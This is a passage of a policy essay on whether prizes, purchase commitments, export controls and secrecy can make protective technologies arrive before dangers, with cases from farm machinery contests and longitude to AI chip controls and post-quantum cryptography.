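Most famous prizes are single events with little to compare them against, but the Royal Agricultural Society of England held contests for farm machinery almost every year from 1839 to 1939. The society published its list of prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, for example by measuring the force needed to pull a plough. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from these contests. They sorted the machines into 12 categories and examined whether a category attracted more entries and patents when the society offered more prizes for it.

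Doubling the prize money in a category raised entries by about 7%, and each extra medal raised them by about 12%. The cash was modest, at about a third of the sale price of a single machine. Offering more cash prizes attracted more entrants, but offering larger ones did not. A gold medal raised entries by 53%, although this estimate is smaller and statistically uncertain after allowing for the cash that the society often offered with it. Manufacturers could use an award in their advertising, which may have been worth more to them than the money.

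The evidence on patents is weaker. Brunt and colleagues found no measurable effect over the whole century, but the society may have chosen prize categories for reasons related to how fast they were already advancing. The most informative years are therefore 1856 to 1872, when it rotated the prizes among three groups of machines on a schedule fixed in 1855. In those years, doubling the prize money raised patents in a category by less than 1%, while a gold medal raised them by 12% to 16%. The society announced only 16 gold medals in all the years studied, so a few unusual contests could have strongly influenced the medal estimate.

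Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors switched categories to follow the prizes. Patenting also rose among inventors who never entered, perhaps because they learned from the list of prizes what farmers wanted. However, because the prizes rotated among categories, an inventor who knew that harvesting machines would have their turn in two years might have held an invention back until then. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. If so, some of the extra patents were for inventions that arrived later than they would have without the prize.

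The contests could improve a machine that already existed. In 1876 the society's representative saw an American harvester that bound the cut corn automatically. The society offered a gold medal for such a machine the next year, but the judges decided that no entry, including the American one, worked well enough. An improved version won in 1878. But nobody won the £1,000 that the society offered in 1852 for a fertiliser as good as Peruvian guano at about £5 a ton, according to the British innovation foundation Nesta. Chemists did not learn to make cheap synthetic nitrogen fertiliser until the early twentieth century.

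### Do prized research topics grow faster?

If medals work partly by attracting attention, honours for completed research might also draw people into a subject. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 scientific prizes and more than 11,000 topics on which the winners had worked. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the previous ten years but had no prizewinner.

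Ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics were producing about 40% more papers and attracting 37% more newcomers than matched topics without a prize. More grant money does not seem to explain the difference, because NIH funding stayed flat after the prize in the topics for which Jin and colleagues had data.

Prize committees may have recognised that a topic was about to grow rapidly, perhaps because of a new instrument. Jin and colleagues therefore describe their result as an association, not proof that prizes cause growth. This is weaker evidence than that from the farm contests, where the categories followed a fixed rotation. Paper counts, like patent counts, don't show when a technology arrives.

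### A promise to buy pneumococcal vaccines

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, when it was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy vaccines against it. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

The scheme was meant to solve what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has built a factory, buyers can press for a price that barely covers the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this may build a small factory, or none. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) explains that donors paid extra for the early doses, and in return companies agreed to keep supplying the vaccine at a lower price of at most $3.50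 a dose. A company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. Gavi expected countries to need 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million a year in 2010, so each could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

By 2018 nearly half of the children in the 73 eligible countries were getting the full course of the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues compared this with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. In the eligible countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer babies would have received it.

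The purchase promise may explain only part of those five years. The comparison starts in 2006 for rotavirus, but the World Health Organization did not recommend that vaccine for every region until 2009, whereas it had recommended the pneumococcal vaccine before the scheme began. According to Gavi's final evaluation, demand could plausibly have been high without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, accept that nobody has a valid counterfactual. They argue that the vaccine saves lives so cheaply that even a small chance of speeding up its use made the scheme worthwhile.

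The scheme shows little sign of having sped up research. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000. That vaccine did not cover the strains most common in poor countries, but two that did were already in advanced development when the donors chose the disease. An earlier evaluation for Gavi found that the commitment had very little influence on research, and the final one found no evidence that it had sped up the development of new vaccines. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, did not qualify until 2019, and its developers had also received substantial grants.

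MSF also blames the two companies for expanding capacity too cautiously. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. But Kremer and colleagues report that shortages of rotavirus vaccine were worse, which suggests that the promise led companies to build capacity faster. The scheme probably brought forward wide deployment in poorer countries by up to about five years, but not the invention of the vaccines.

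The economists who proposed purchase commitments in 2004 had more distant goals in mind, such as a malaria vaccine. Kremer and colleagues suggest that donors might prefer easier targets because companies with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby, and because politicians want results while they are still in office.

### The longitude prize

The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so sailors can work out their longitude by comparing local time with the time at a known place. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a practical way of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree, and smaller sums for less accurate methods. Half a degree is two minutes of time, so on a six-week voyage a clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day.

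The clockmaker John Harrison completed a successful sea clock in 1759, according to AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025), 45 years after Parliament offered its prize. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues that the large prize did little, though people often cite Harrison's clock as proof that prizes work. The prize's commissioners rejected more than a hundred proposals and did not meet as a group until 1737. They then began paying for Harrison's experiments from a smaller budget, and did so for about three decades. Tobias Mayer, whose tables of the moon's position provided a rival method, was born nine years after the offer and sent in his results only after friends urged him to.

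Burton and Nicholas (2017) are more favourable to prizes. In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, they argue from data on chronometer inventors that the prize drew key people to the problem and that payments along the way helped them continue. But Nicholas (2015) reported in an earlier draft of the paper that the timing of those payments had no systematic effect on how many inventors took part or how many patents they filed.

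Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, doubts that the British longitude prize was necessary. Spain, Venice and Holland had offered large rewards earlier without getting a solution, so money alone was evidently not enough. Anyone who solved such an important problem could also have expected large profits without a prize. Clockmaking may have been nearly good enough when Britain made its offer, so the prize might have brought the solution forward by decades or hardly at all. Even if the commissioners did speed things up, much of that effect may have come from their grants.

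The date of arrival is also disputed. Harrison had demonstrated one excellent clock, but the commissioners paid other clockmakers to make the design affordable. The historian Jim Bennett, quoted in The Map Room's *Harrison Reassessed*, doubts that Harrison solved the problem "in a practical sense".

### Which protective tools suit a prize?

Harrison and the commissioners argued for years about whether the clock met Parliament's terms. *Law and Longitude* argues that the commissioners' reading of the law was reasonable, although many popular accounts say they cheated Harrison. A prize works best when the funder can describe the result in advance and has a conclusive test for it. Inventors who fear that the funder won't pay will behave as if the prize were smaller. Khan gives the example of Nicolas Leblanc, who found a way to make soda from salt after the French Academy of Sciences offered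 a prize for one, but never received the money.

Protein structure prediction meets both conditions. Since 1994, researchers have predicted the shapes of proteins in a contest called CASP, and the organisers have compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. Works in Progress credits the contest with dramatic improvements, although it has no major cash prize. But a contest with a good test may not produce a useful result. In 2006 the film company Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its customers' tastes. The contest drew some 27,000 entrants, but Netflix later reported that the winning code was of limited use, partly because its business had changed.

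Prizes may be particularly helpful for protective technologies that few people would otherwise pay for. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand awards the Royal Society of Arts made between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually chose patents and ignored the society's prizes. According to Works in Progress, the society rewarded one of the inventors of the lifeboat and offered a prize for a device to replace the children who climbed and cleaned chimneys. George Smart won that prize in the early 1800s, but having a substitute was not enough to end the use of climbing boys, which continued until Parliament effectively stopped it in 1875.

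A funder can write clear rules for a mask filter, a diagnostic test or a vaccine against an existing disease, because entries can be tested against a hazard that already exists. A vaccine against a virus that nobody has yet engineered is much harder to judge. The funder could test entries on a secret set of existing viruses, but a vaccine that did well against those might still fail against the new one. Computer security has a similar problem because attackers change their methods, but DARPA was able to score its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws for the competing programs to find. A funder can hardly specify a safety device for a machine that nobody has designed yet.

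### Can a prize change the order?

The farm contests increased inventive effort, but nobody knows whether they made any machine arrive sooner. The longitude prize may have brought forward a method of finding longitude, though not by a measurable amount. The pneumococcal commitment probably brought forward wide deployment of the vaccine, shortening the time children spent without protection. The disease was already killing children, so this was not a case of protection arriving before the danger. The pneumococcal vaccine also spread faster than the rotavirus vaccine, but their order matters little here because neither protects against the other's disease.

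Letting other people choose the method also gives the funder less control over which technologies arrive first. Parliament would have paid for either a clock or lunar tables, so its longitude prize favoured neither. Leaving the method open is sensible if any form of protection will do. But if one method would also make the danger arrive sooner, the funder will reward it as much as a safer one unless the rules exclude it.

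## Can export controls and secrecy hold a technology back?

A government can also change the order in which two technologies arrive by slowing the dangerous one. Export controls make companies get a licence before they sell certain goods, software or know-how abroad, and secrecy orders forbid inventors to publish. Governments have used both for decades, but usually to hold back a rival country, and that may not change when the technology first appears anywhere in the world.

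### How a control can work against itself

An export control takes away inputs that a country was buying. It also makes domestic substitutes more profitable to produce, because local firms that could never compete with the imports gain customers who have no other supplier.

Suppose a country would need six years to develop a technology using imported parts. An export control halves its speed until local firms can make equally good parts, which takes four years. In that time the country does two years' worth of work. It then needs four more years at full speed, so it finishes in year 8 instead of year 6. The delay equals the time needed to develop a substitute multiplied by the share of speed lost, or 4 × 0.5 = 2 years. If the substitute took ten years, the delay would be five years.

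A leaky control can be worse than none. If smuggling and loopholes let the country keep working at 90% of its usual speed, it loses only about five months over a four-year wait for substitutes. Local firms may still develop those substitutes because they fear a stricter control, and once they succeed, restricting the same parts again has no effect.

### Uranium centrifuges

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries agreed on lists of nuclear equipment that they would sell only under strict conditions. By then knowledge of the centrifuge had spread. The Soviet Union released the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe in 1956. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp) describes how American agents intercepted him and persuaded him to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. That work led to new centrifuges in the United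 States and at Urenco, a company owned by British, Dutch and German partners. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took Urenco's designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, reviewed the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and argued that nearly any state can now build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or controlled imports. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with few staff and modest technical resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp argues that the technology did not change while countries' industrial skills grew, so access to it stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

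Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. If many more could have made the material, something other than a lack of equipment must have restrained them. Kemp wants governments to pay more attention to the security threats and desire for status that lead states to seek a bomb. Sandberg also thinks non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on legal restrictions, although the engineering was difficult enough to make restricting materials and key components practical.

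This evidence does not rule out the narrower claim that controls slowed the countries that tried. A programme that eventually succeeded may have lost years searching for special steel or bearings. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from Khan's network and gave up in 2003 without a working plant. No reliable estimate of the average delay exists.

### Encryption and satellites

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, so they often wrote a strong version for customers at home and a weak one for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit message in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations.

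Sandberg says the portability of computer code and the growth of trade on the internet made export controls on encryption largely ineffective. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

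Nobody has estimated how long the controls delayed the use of strong encryption abroad. They probably delayed it somewhat, since many people used whatever encryption came with their browser. But encryption protects ordinary users, so any delay left them exposed for longer. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys.

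Satellites were much harder to copy than software. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-made satellite crashed, and American companies helped investigate. Congress feared their advice would improve China's missiles, and from 1999 the United States controlled commercial satellites as munitions. China lost most of its Western launch customers because nearly every Western satellite contained American parts. A European manufacturer began selling satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several.

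The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the following decade. The export controls may not explain the whole decline, because demand for communications satellites collapsed around 2001 and European firms were already improving. But American officials were concerned enough to loosen the rules for most commercial satellites in 2014, while keeping the ban on sales to China. No good estimate exists of how much the controls delayed Chinese rockets or missiles, and China put its first astronaut in orbit in 2003.

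### Secret patents

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. It lifted the orders en masse when the war ended. Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the policy appears to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But companies that received orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. Secrecy also kept some inventions off the market and held back later work that could have built on them.

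Inventions kept secret for longer seem to have had less influence on later ones. Other patents later cited the secret applications from 1945 about 15% more than those from 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). The oldest applications could have been secret for about five years longer, but inventions from 1945 may also have been more useful in peacetime. An earlier draft of *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) described follow-on invention as "reduced and delayed", but citation counts cannot show how many years the delay lasted.

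A secrecy order, unlike an export control, holds back inventors in the country that imposes it. That may suit a government trying to delay a technology everywhere, but it also slows any protective research that needs the same information. Secrecy fails as soon as other people have the idea independently, as they did with the nuclear chain reaction after the discovery of fission was published.

### AI chips since October 2022

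Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, whose supply chain is unusually narrow. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the best chips and the equipment for making them.

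The first rule covered chips that were both powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections in China, the A800 and H800, until the US government restricted those too in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In 2025 the US government blocked a weaker chip, the H20, and allowed it again within months. In December it said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the controls expanded "in fits and starts". These changes make it hard to compare Chinese progress before and after any one date.

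Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, so that only data crossed the border. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said that it wanted to prevent such remote computing from defeating the existing restrictions. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

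The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, or little more than a third of the similar chips DeepSeek used for V3. The government counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot stay under the limit just by spreading its work across several buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

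The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass the chips on. American-owned customers are exempt. The rule cancelled most of a January 2025 rule that the government had never enforced, including a control on exporting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

### Signs of a delay, and of substitution

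In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's share excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. New capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the American stock had grown at that rate, it would have matched China's present stock a little over two years ago. Export controls are probably one reason for the difference, but American companies have also spent far more on data centres.

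Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing altogether, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release a new flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both forecasts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies and were made within days of the rule taking effect. A company that wants the rule relaxed may also have reason to emphasise the harm.

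Z.AI also provides an example of substitution. In the week that its delay became public, it released GLM-5.4, built on an older model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Z.AI said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, which would let companies do more with scarce chips. China has also spent heavily on making its own chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced chip made in China without ASML's best machines. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so the controls strengthened an existing effort.

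Broader research on Chinese firms fits a mixture of the two effects. The economists Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei compared Chinese and American patents over the first two decades of this century. Where the two countries' technologies drew apart, Chinese firms filed more patents but became less productive and less valuable. This is only an association, and the data predate the 2022 controls.

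### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of what AI models can do. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of 7 months. Several newer measures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which users can access only through the developer. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

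Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the day a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity.

| Measure | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese behind American | 7 months on average |
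| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight behind closed | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, task length | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight behind closed, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) behind closed | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) behind closed | 177 days |

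These lags don't measure how much time the controls gained. Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, yet its open-weight model is almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's. Catching up takes time even without export controls, and Amazon may have other reasons for not publishing a better model. The lags also exclude private models, so the true gaps between the laboratories could be larger or smaller.

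The lag also did not grow steadily as the controls tightened. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. These are only three models, and without controls the Chinese companies might have caught up completely. But anyone who claims the controls gained a year has to explain why the public gap is so much shorter.

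Moonshot's forecast is a better guide to what a tighter control might achieve. A model's lag grows by a day every day until its developer replaces it, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in the month after its release. If each major release starts two months behind, with six months between releases, the lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. With a year between releases, it grows from two months to fourteen and averages eight. The longer interval would therefore add three months to the average lag, or more if the later models also started further behind.

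### Distillation

The gap in model capability is much smaller than the gap in computing power, partly because of distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. This avoids some of the expense of finding good answers by trial and error. Chip controls cannot prevent it, because the developer needs only access to the stronger model, not its weights.

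OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to stop distillation, and The Business Times reports that their efforts have slowed Chinese development. One person familiar with Z.AI's plans said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, which the company had first meant to release in November 2026. If so, companies' control over who uses their models, and how, may add to the delay from chip controls. The two effects are difficult to separate because Z.AI met both obstacles at about the same time.

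Distillation also helps explain why the lag can stay short while the leaders move quickly, because every public release gives followers a better model to learn from. But copying answers does not by itself take a follower far past the model it copies, so distillation is better for closing a gap than for producing a capability that nobody has yet.

### Delaying one country or delaying the world

According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023. Slowing Chinese developers therefore barely changes when a new AI capability first appears anywhere in the world, unless a Chinese company would otherwise have taken the lead. Delaying that date would require slowing the American companies, for example through a voluntary pause.

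Chip controls could even speed up the leading American developers, because chips that Chinese customers can't rent become available to others. Shortly after the rule took effect, The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7% from the end of October, to $7.19. A one-month price drop could have many causes, but if the chips do go to American developers, the rule has moved computing power to the companies that were already ahead.

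A longer American lead might still help if the leading companies used it to work on safety without fear of being overtaken. Export controls can only give them the time, and the companies would have to choose to spend it on safety.

The case for a control is different when the danger comes from wide availability, such as criminals downloading a capable model. The date that matters is then when somebody publishes one, and Chinese companies publish the best. But restricting those companies would have limited benefit because others publish models too. If all the Chinese open-weight models had disappeared on 3 December 2026, people could still have downloaded Amazon's Ergo, which was only 84 days further behind.

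### When controls buy time

Sandberg's review of past bans suggests that they work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and the bans seem to have held mainly because hardly anyone wanted a clone. Encryption did not meet the first two conditions, since it could be sent as a file and millions of people wanted it.

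The number of suppliers matters because a buyer needs only one that is willing to sell. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders continued to support stem-cell work and American states added their own money. European satellite makers filled a similar gap. By contrast, no other company has yet sold a machine that can replace ASML's best, so controls on chipmaking equipment are more likely to last than controls on finished chips, which people can smuggle or rent.

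A physical bottleneck lasts only until someone finds a way around it, as centrifuge builders did when their own industries improved. Demand for advanced AI is as strong as demand for any technology, so buyers will pay for smuggling, distillation and substitutes all at once. On the present evidence, a funder planning protective work around the chip controls should expect them to delay a capability's wide availability by months, but not to delay its first appearance.

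## Has a protective technology ever been made to arrive before the danger?

Two protective technologies were ready before the dangers they guard against: encryption that should resist quantum computers, and a weakened bacterium for early experiments in genetic engineering. Cryptographers had decades to prepare because large quantum computers are extremely hard to build. Biologists had far less time, but gained some by agreeing to postpone their riskiest experiments.

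### What quantum computers threaten

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key even though someone may be listening. They use public-key cryptography, which depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. RSA, one of the most common systems, multiplies two large prime numbers. Anyone can see the result, which has up to 617 digits in RSA-2048, but an ordinary computer cannot feasibly find the primes.

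Quantum computers can solve a few kinds of problem in far fewer steps than ordinary computers. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method that such a machine could use to find the prime factors of large numbers efficiently, which would break RSA encryption. The same method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA. Cryptographers had an exact description of the attack long before anyone had a machine that could carry it out. Sandberg considers the search for replacements for both systems a clear example of differential technology development.

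The replacements have to handle both key exchange and digital signatures. Key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key, which they then use with a faster cipher that quantum computers threaten much less. Digital signatures prove that a website or software update comes from its supposed source. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) published one standard for key exchange, ML-KEM, and two for signatures. ML-DSA is the main signature standard, and the other, which uses different mathematics, is a backup in case ML-DSA fails.

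ML-KEM hides a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 3 and y = 5. Anyone who sees 2x + 7y = 41 and 4x + y = 17 can find them with school algebra. If whoever publishes the equations adds a small random error to each answer, making them 42 and 16, the same algebra gives x ≈ 2.7 and y ≈ 5.2. With two unknowns, an attacker can still find the secret by trying nearby whole numbers, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns, and the errors grow as the attacker combines equations. The numbers also wrap around, as on a clock, so a wrong guess gives little hint of the right one. Mathematicians can restate this as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

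### How cryptographers broke the candidates

NIST called for proposals in 2016 and assessed 82 from 25 countries. It offered no prize money, but winners would see their designs used worldwide. No test can prove that such a scheme is secure, so NIST published the proposals and gave other cryptographers years to attack them.

Within weeks, researchers had broken several of the schemes submitted to NIST. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM in Zurich, showed how to recover a secret key from the smallest version of Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round. The attack took about a weekend on a laptop. That July NIST kept SIKE, a key-exchange scheme based on an idea that had been public since 2011, for further study. Within a month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, in Belgium, had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither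 attack needed a quantum computer.

Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, had already tried SIKE on real connections in 2019. They combined it with an elliptic-curve method so an attacker would have to break both, which kept those users protected when SIKE was broken. But anyone who recorded the connections will be able to read them once a quantum computer can break the elliptic-curve method.

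### How much did funding contribute?

Much of the basic mathematics predates the contest, and some predates Shor's work. Researchers proposed one family of quantum-resistant encryption in 1978 and one of signatures in 1979, for reasons unrelated to quantum computers. Lattice encryption dates from the 1990s, and Oded Regev described the problem of equations with errors in 2005. The European Union gave one group of researchers about €4 million from 2015, and other governments supported similar work through ordinary research grants. Google was testing a lattice scheme in its Chrome browser by 2016.

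So the contest probably did little to speed up the invention of quantum-resistant encryption. It probably did more to let people rely on it sooner, because it gave cryptographers a reason to attack the same few designs and gave companies a common standard. The US National Security Agency (NSA) helped create demand by announcing in 2015 that it planned to switch to quantum-resistant encryption.

Nobody can say exactly how many years NIST saved by starting early. If it had started in 2025 and taken the same eight years, the standards would have appeared in 2033. Some companies would have adopted quantum-resistant encryption without the standards, but other organisations would probably have waited for them.

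### Quantum computers in late 2026

Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of how large a machine would need to be to break today's encryption have fallen quickly. In 2019 the figure for RSA-2048 was about 20 million physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google reduced it to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) put the figure for a widely used size of elliptic curve at about half a million.

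Two estimates from late 2026 go further. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) mainly shortens the calculation. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) assumes a different kind of hardware that suppresses one of the two main types of error.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
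| Pappalardo, October 2026 | 22,593 "cat" qubits | 3.14 days |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | 1 million | 2.66 days |

The cat-qubit figure is not directly comparable with the others because it assumes that one type of error never happens. *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026) reports that estimates for cat qubits have also fallen, from 350,000 in 2023. Much of the progress comes from better algorithms, so the danger can come closer even in a year when the hardware hardly improves.

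Existing machines still fall far short of these requirements. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports that IBM and the University of Chicago ran a calculation in autumn 2026 with 70 logical qubits and 468 operations of the most demanding type. The November estimate for RSA-2048 calls for 2,358 logical qubits, about 34 times as many, and roughly a billion of those operations, more than two million times as many. Errors would also have to be much rarer, since a single one can spoil a long calculation.

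### Why inventing the protection was not enough

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them when a quantum computer becomes available. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA officials believe adversaries are already doing this. New encryption cannot protect a message that someone has already copied. If a machine that can break the old encryption arrives in year *D*, and a message must stay secret for *L* years, the sender needs the new encryption by year *D* − *L*.

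| How long the message must stay secret | Deadline if the machine arrives in 2030 | In 2035 | In 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2029 | 2034 | 2044 |
| 10 years | 2020 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 25 years | 2005 | 2010 | 2020 |

The arrival dates in the table are only examples, but even with the latest one, the deadline for protecting a 25-year secret passed four years before NIST published its standards. If an attacker recorded a message sent with the old encryption in July 2024, its contents will stay secret for 25 years only if no capable machine exists before 2049. The protection should therefore be counted as arriving when it is widely deployed, and it can still be too late for some messages even if it reaches every computer before the first capable machine exists.

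Signatures have a later deadline because a forged signature is useful only if someone still trusts the old system when the attacker makes it. Recording today's traffic therefore does not help the attacker. Equipment that stays in use for decades with a fixed method of checking signatures is an exception. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that replacing such equipment could be costly.

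### How far the switch has gone

In October 2025, most of the human traffic that Cloudflare handles was using quantum-resistant key exchange, according to the company's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). Cloudflare had turned the technology on by default in October 2022, and heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth to browser updates. A browser maker could switch millions of users at once, without most of them having to decide anything, which is much easier than persuading each of them to buy a new product.

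Signatures are further behind than key exchange. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that key exchange was more urgent because traffic recorded now could be decrypted later. Signatures are also harder to change because they involve long-lived keys and certificates from many organisations (SiliconANGLE, 2026). After the switch, companies must turn off the old methods, or an attacker may trick a computer into using them, as happened with the weak encryption left over from American export controls.

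Cloudflare and Google aim to switch to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. A June 2026 executive order requires US agencies to move their most important systems to the new key exchange by 2030 and the new signatures by 2031, and to finish the whole switch by 2035. In 2024 the White House estimated that the federal switch would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, far more than governments spent developing the new cryptography. In October 2026 NIST was still advising agencies on which systems to move first (Coker 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

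### Attacks that nobody had planned for

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind the cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Independent cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, making it much slower than existing attacks that are already impractical. It is faster than those attacks only for lattices with far larger components than the standards use.

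The attack still weakens confidence in the structured lattices that make the standards efficient, and the cryptographers expect others to improve the attack. They advised organisations to keep switching, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the old systems. They also want NIST to standardise more schemes that use different mathematics. If ML-KEM were broken before organisations could replace it, having it ready before quantum computers arrived would have helped little.

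On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies have not named the affected systems or said whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Both now plan to finish switching their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

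People had planned the switch to new encryption standards around forecasts of when quantum computers would arrive, but AI may break some of the old encryption first. Partly by luck, the new standards should help in that case too, because they rely on different mathematics.

### The bacterium that could not live outside the laboratory

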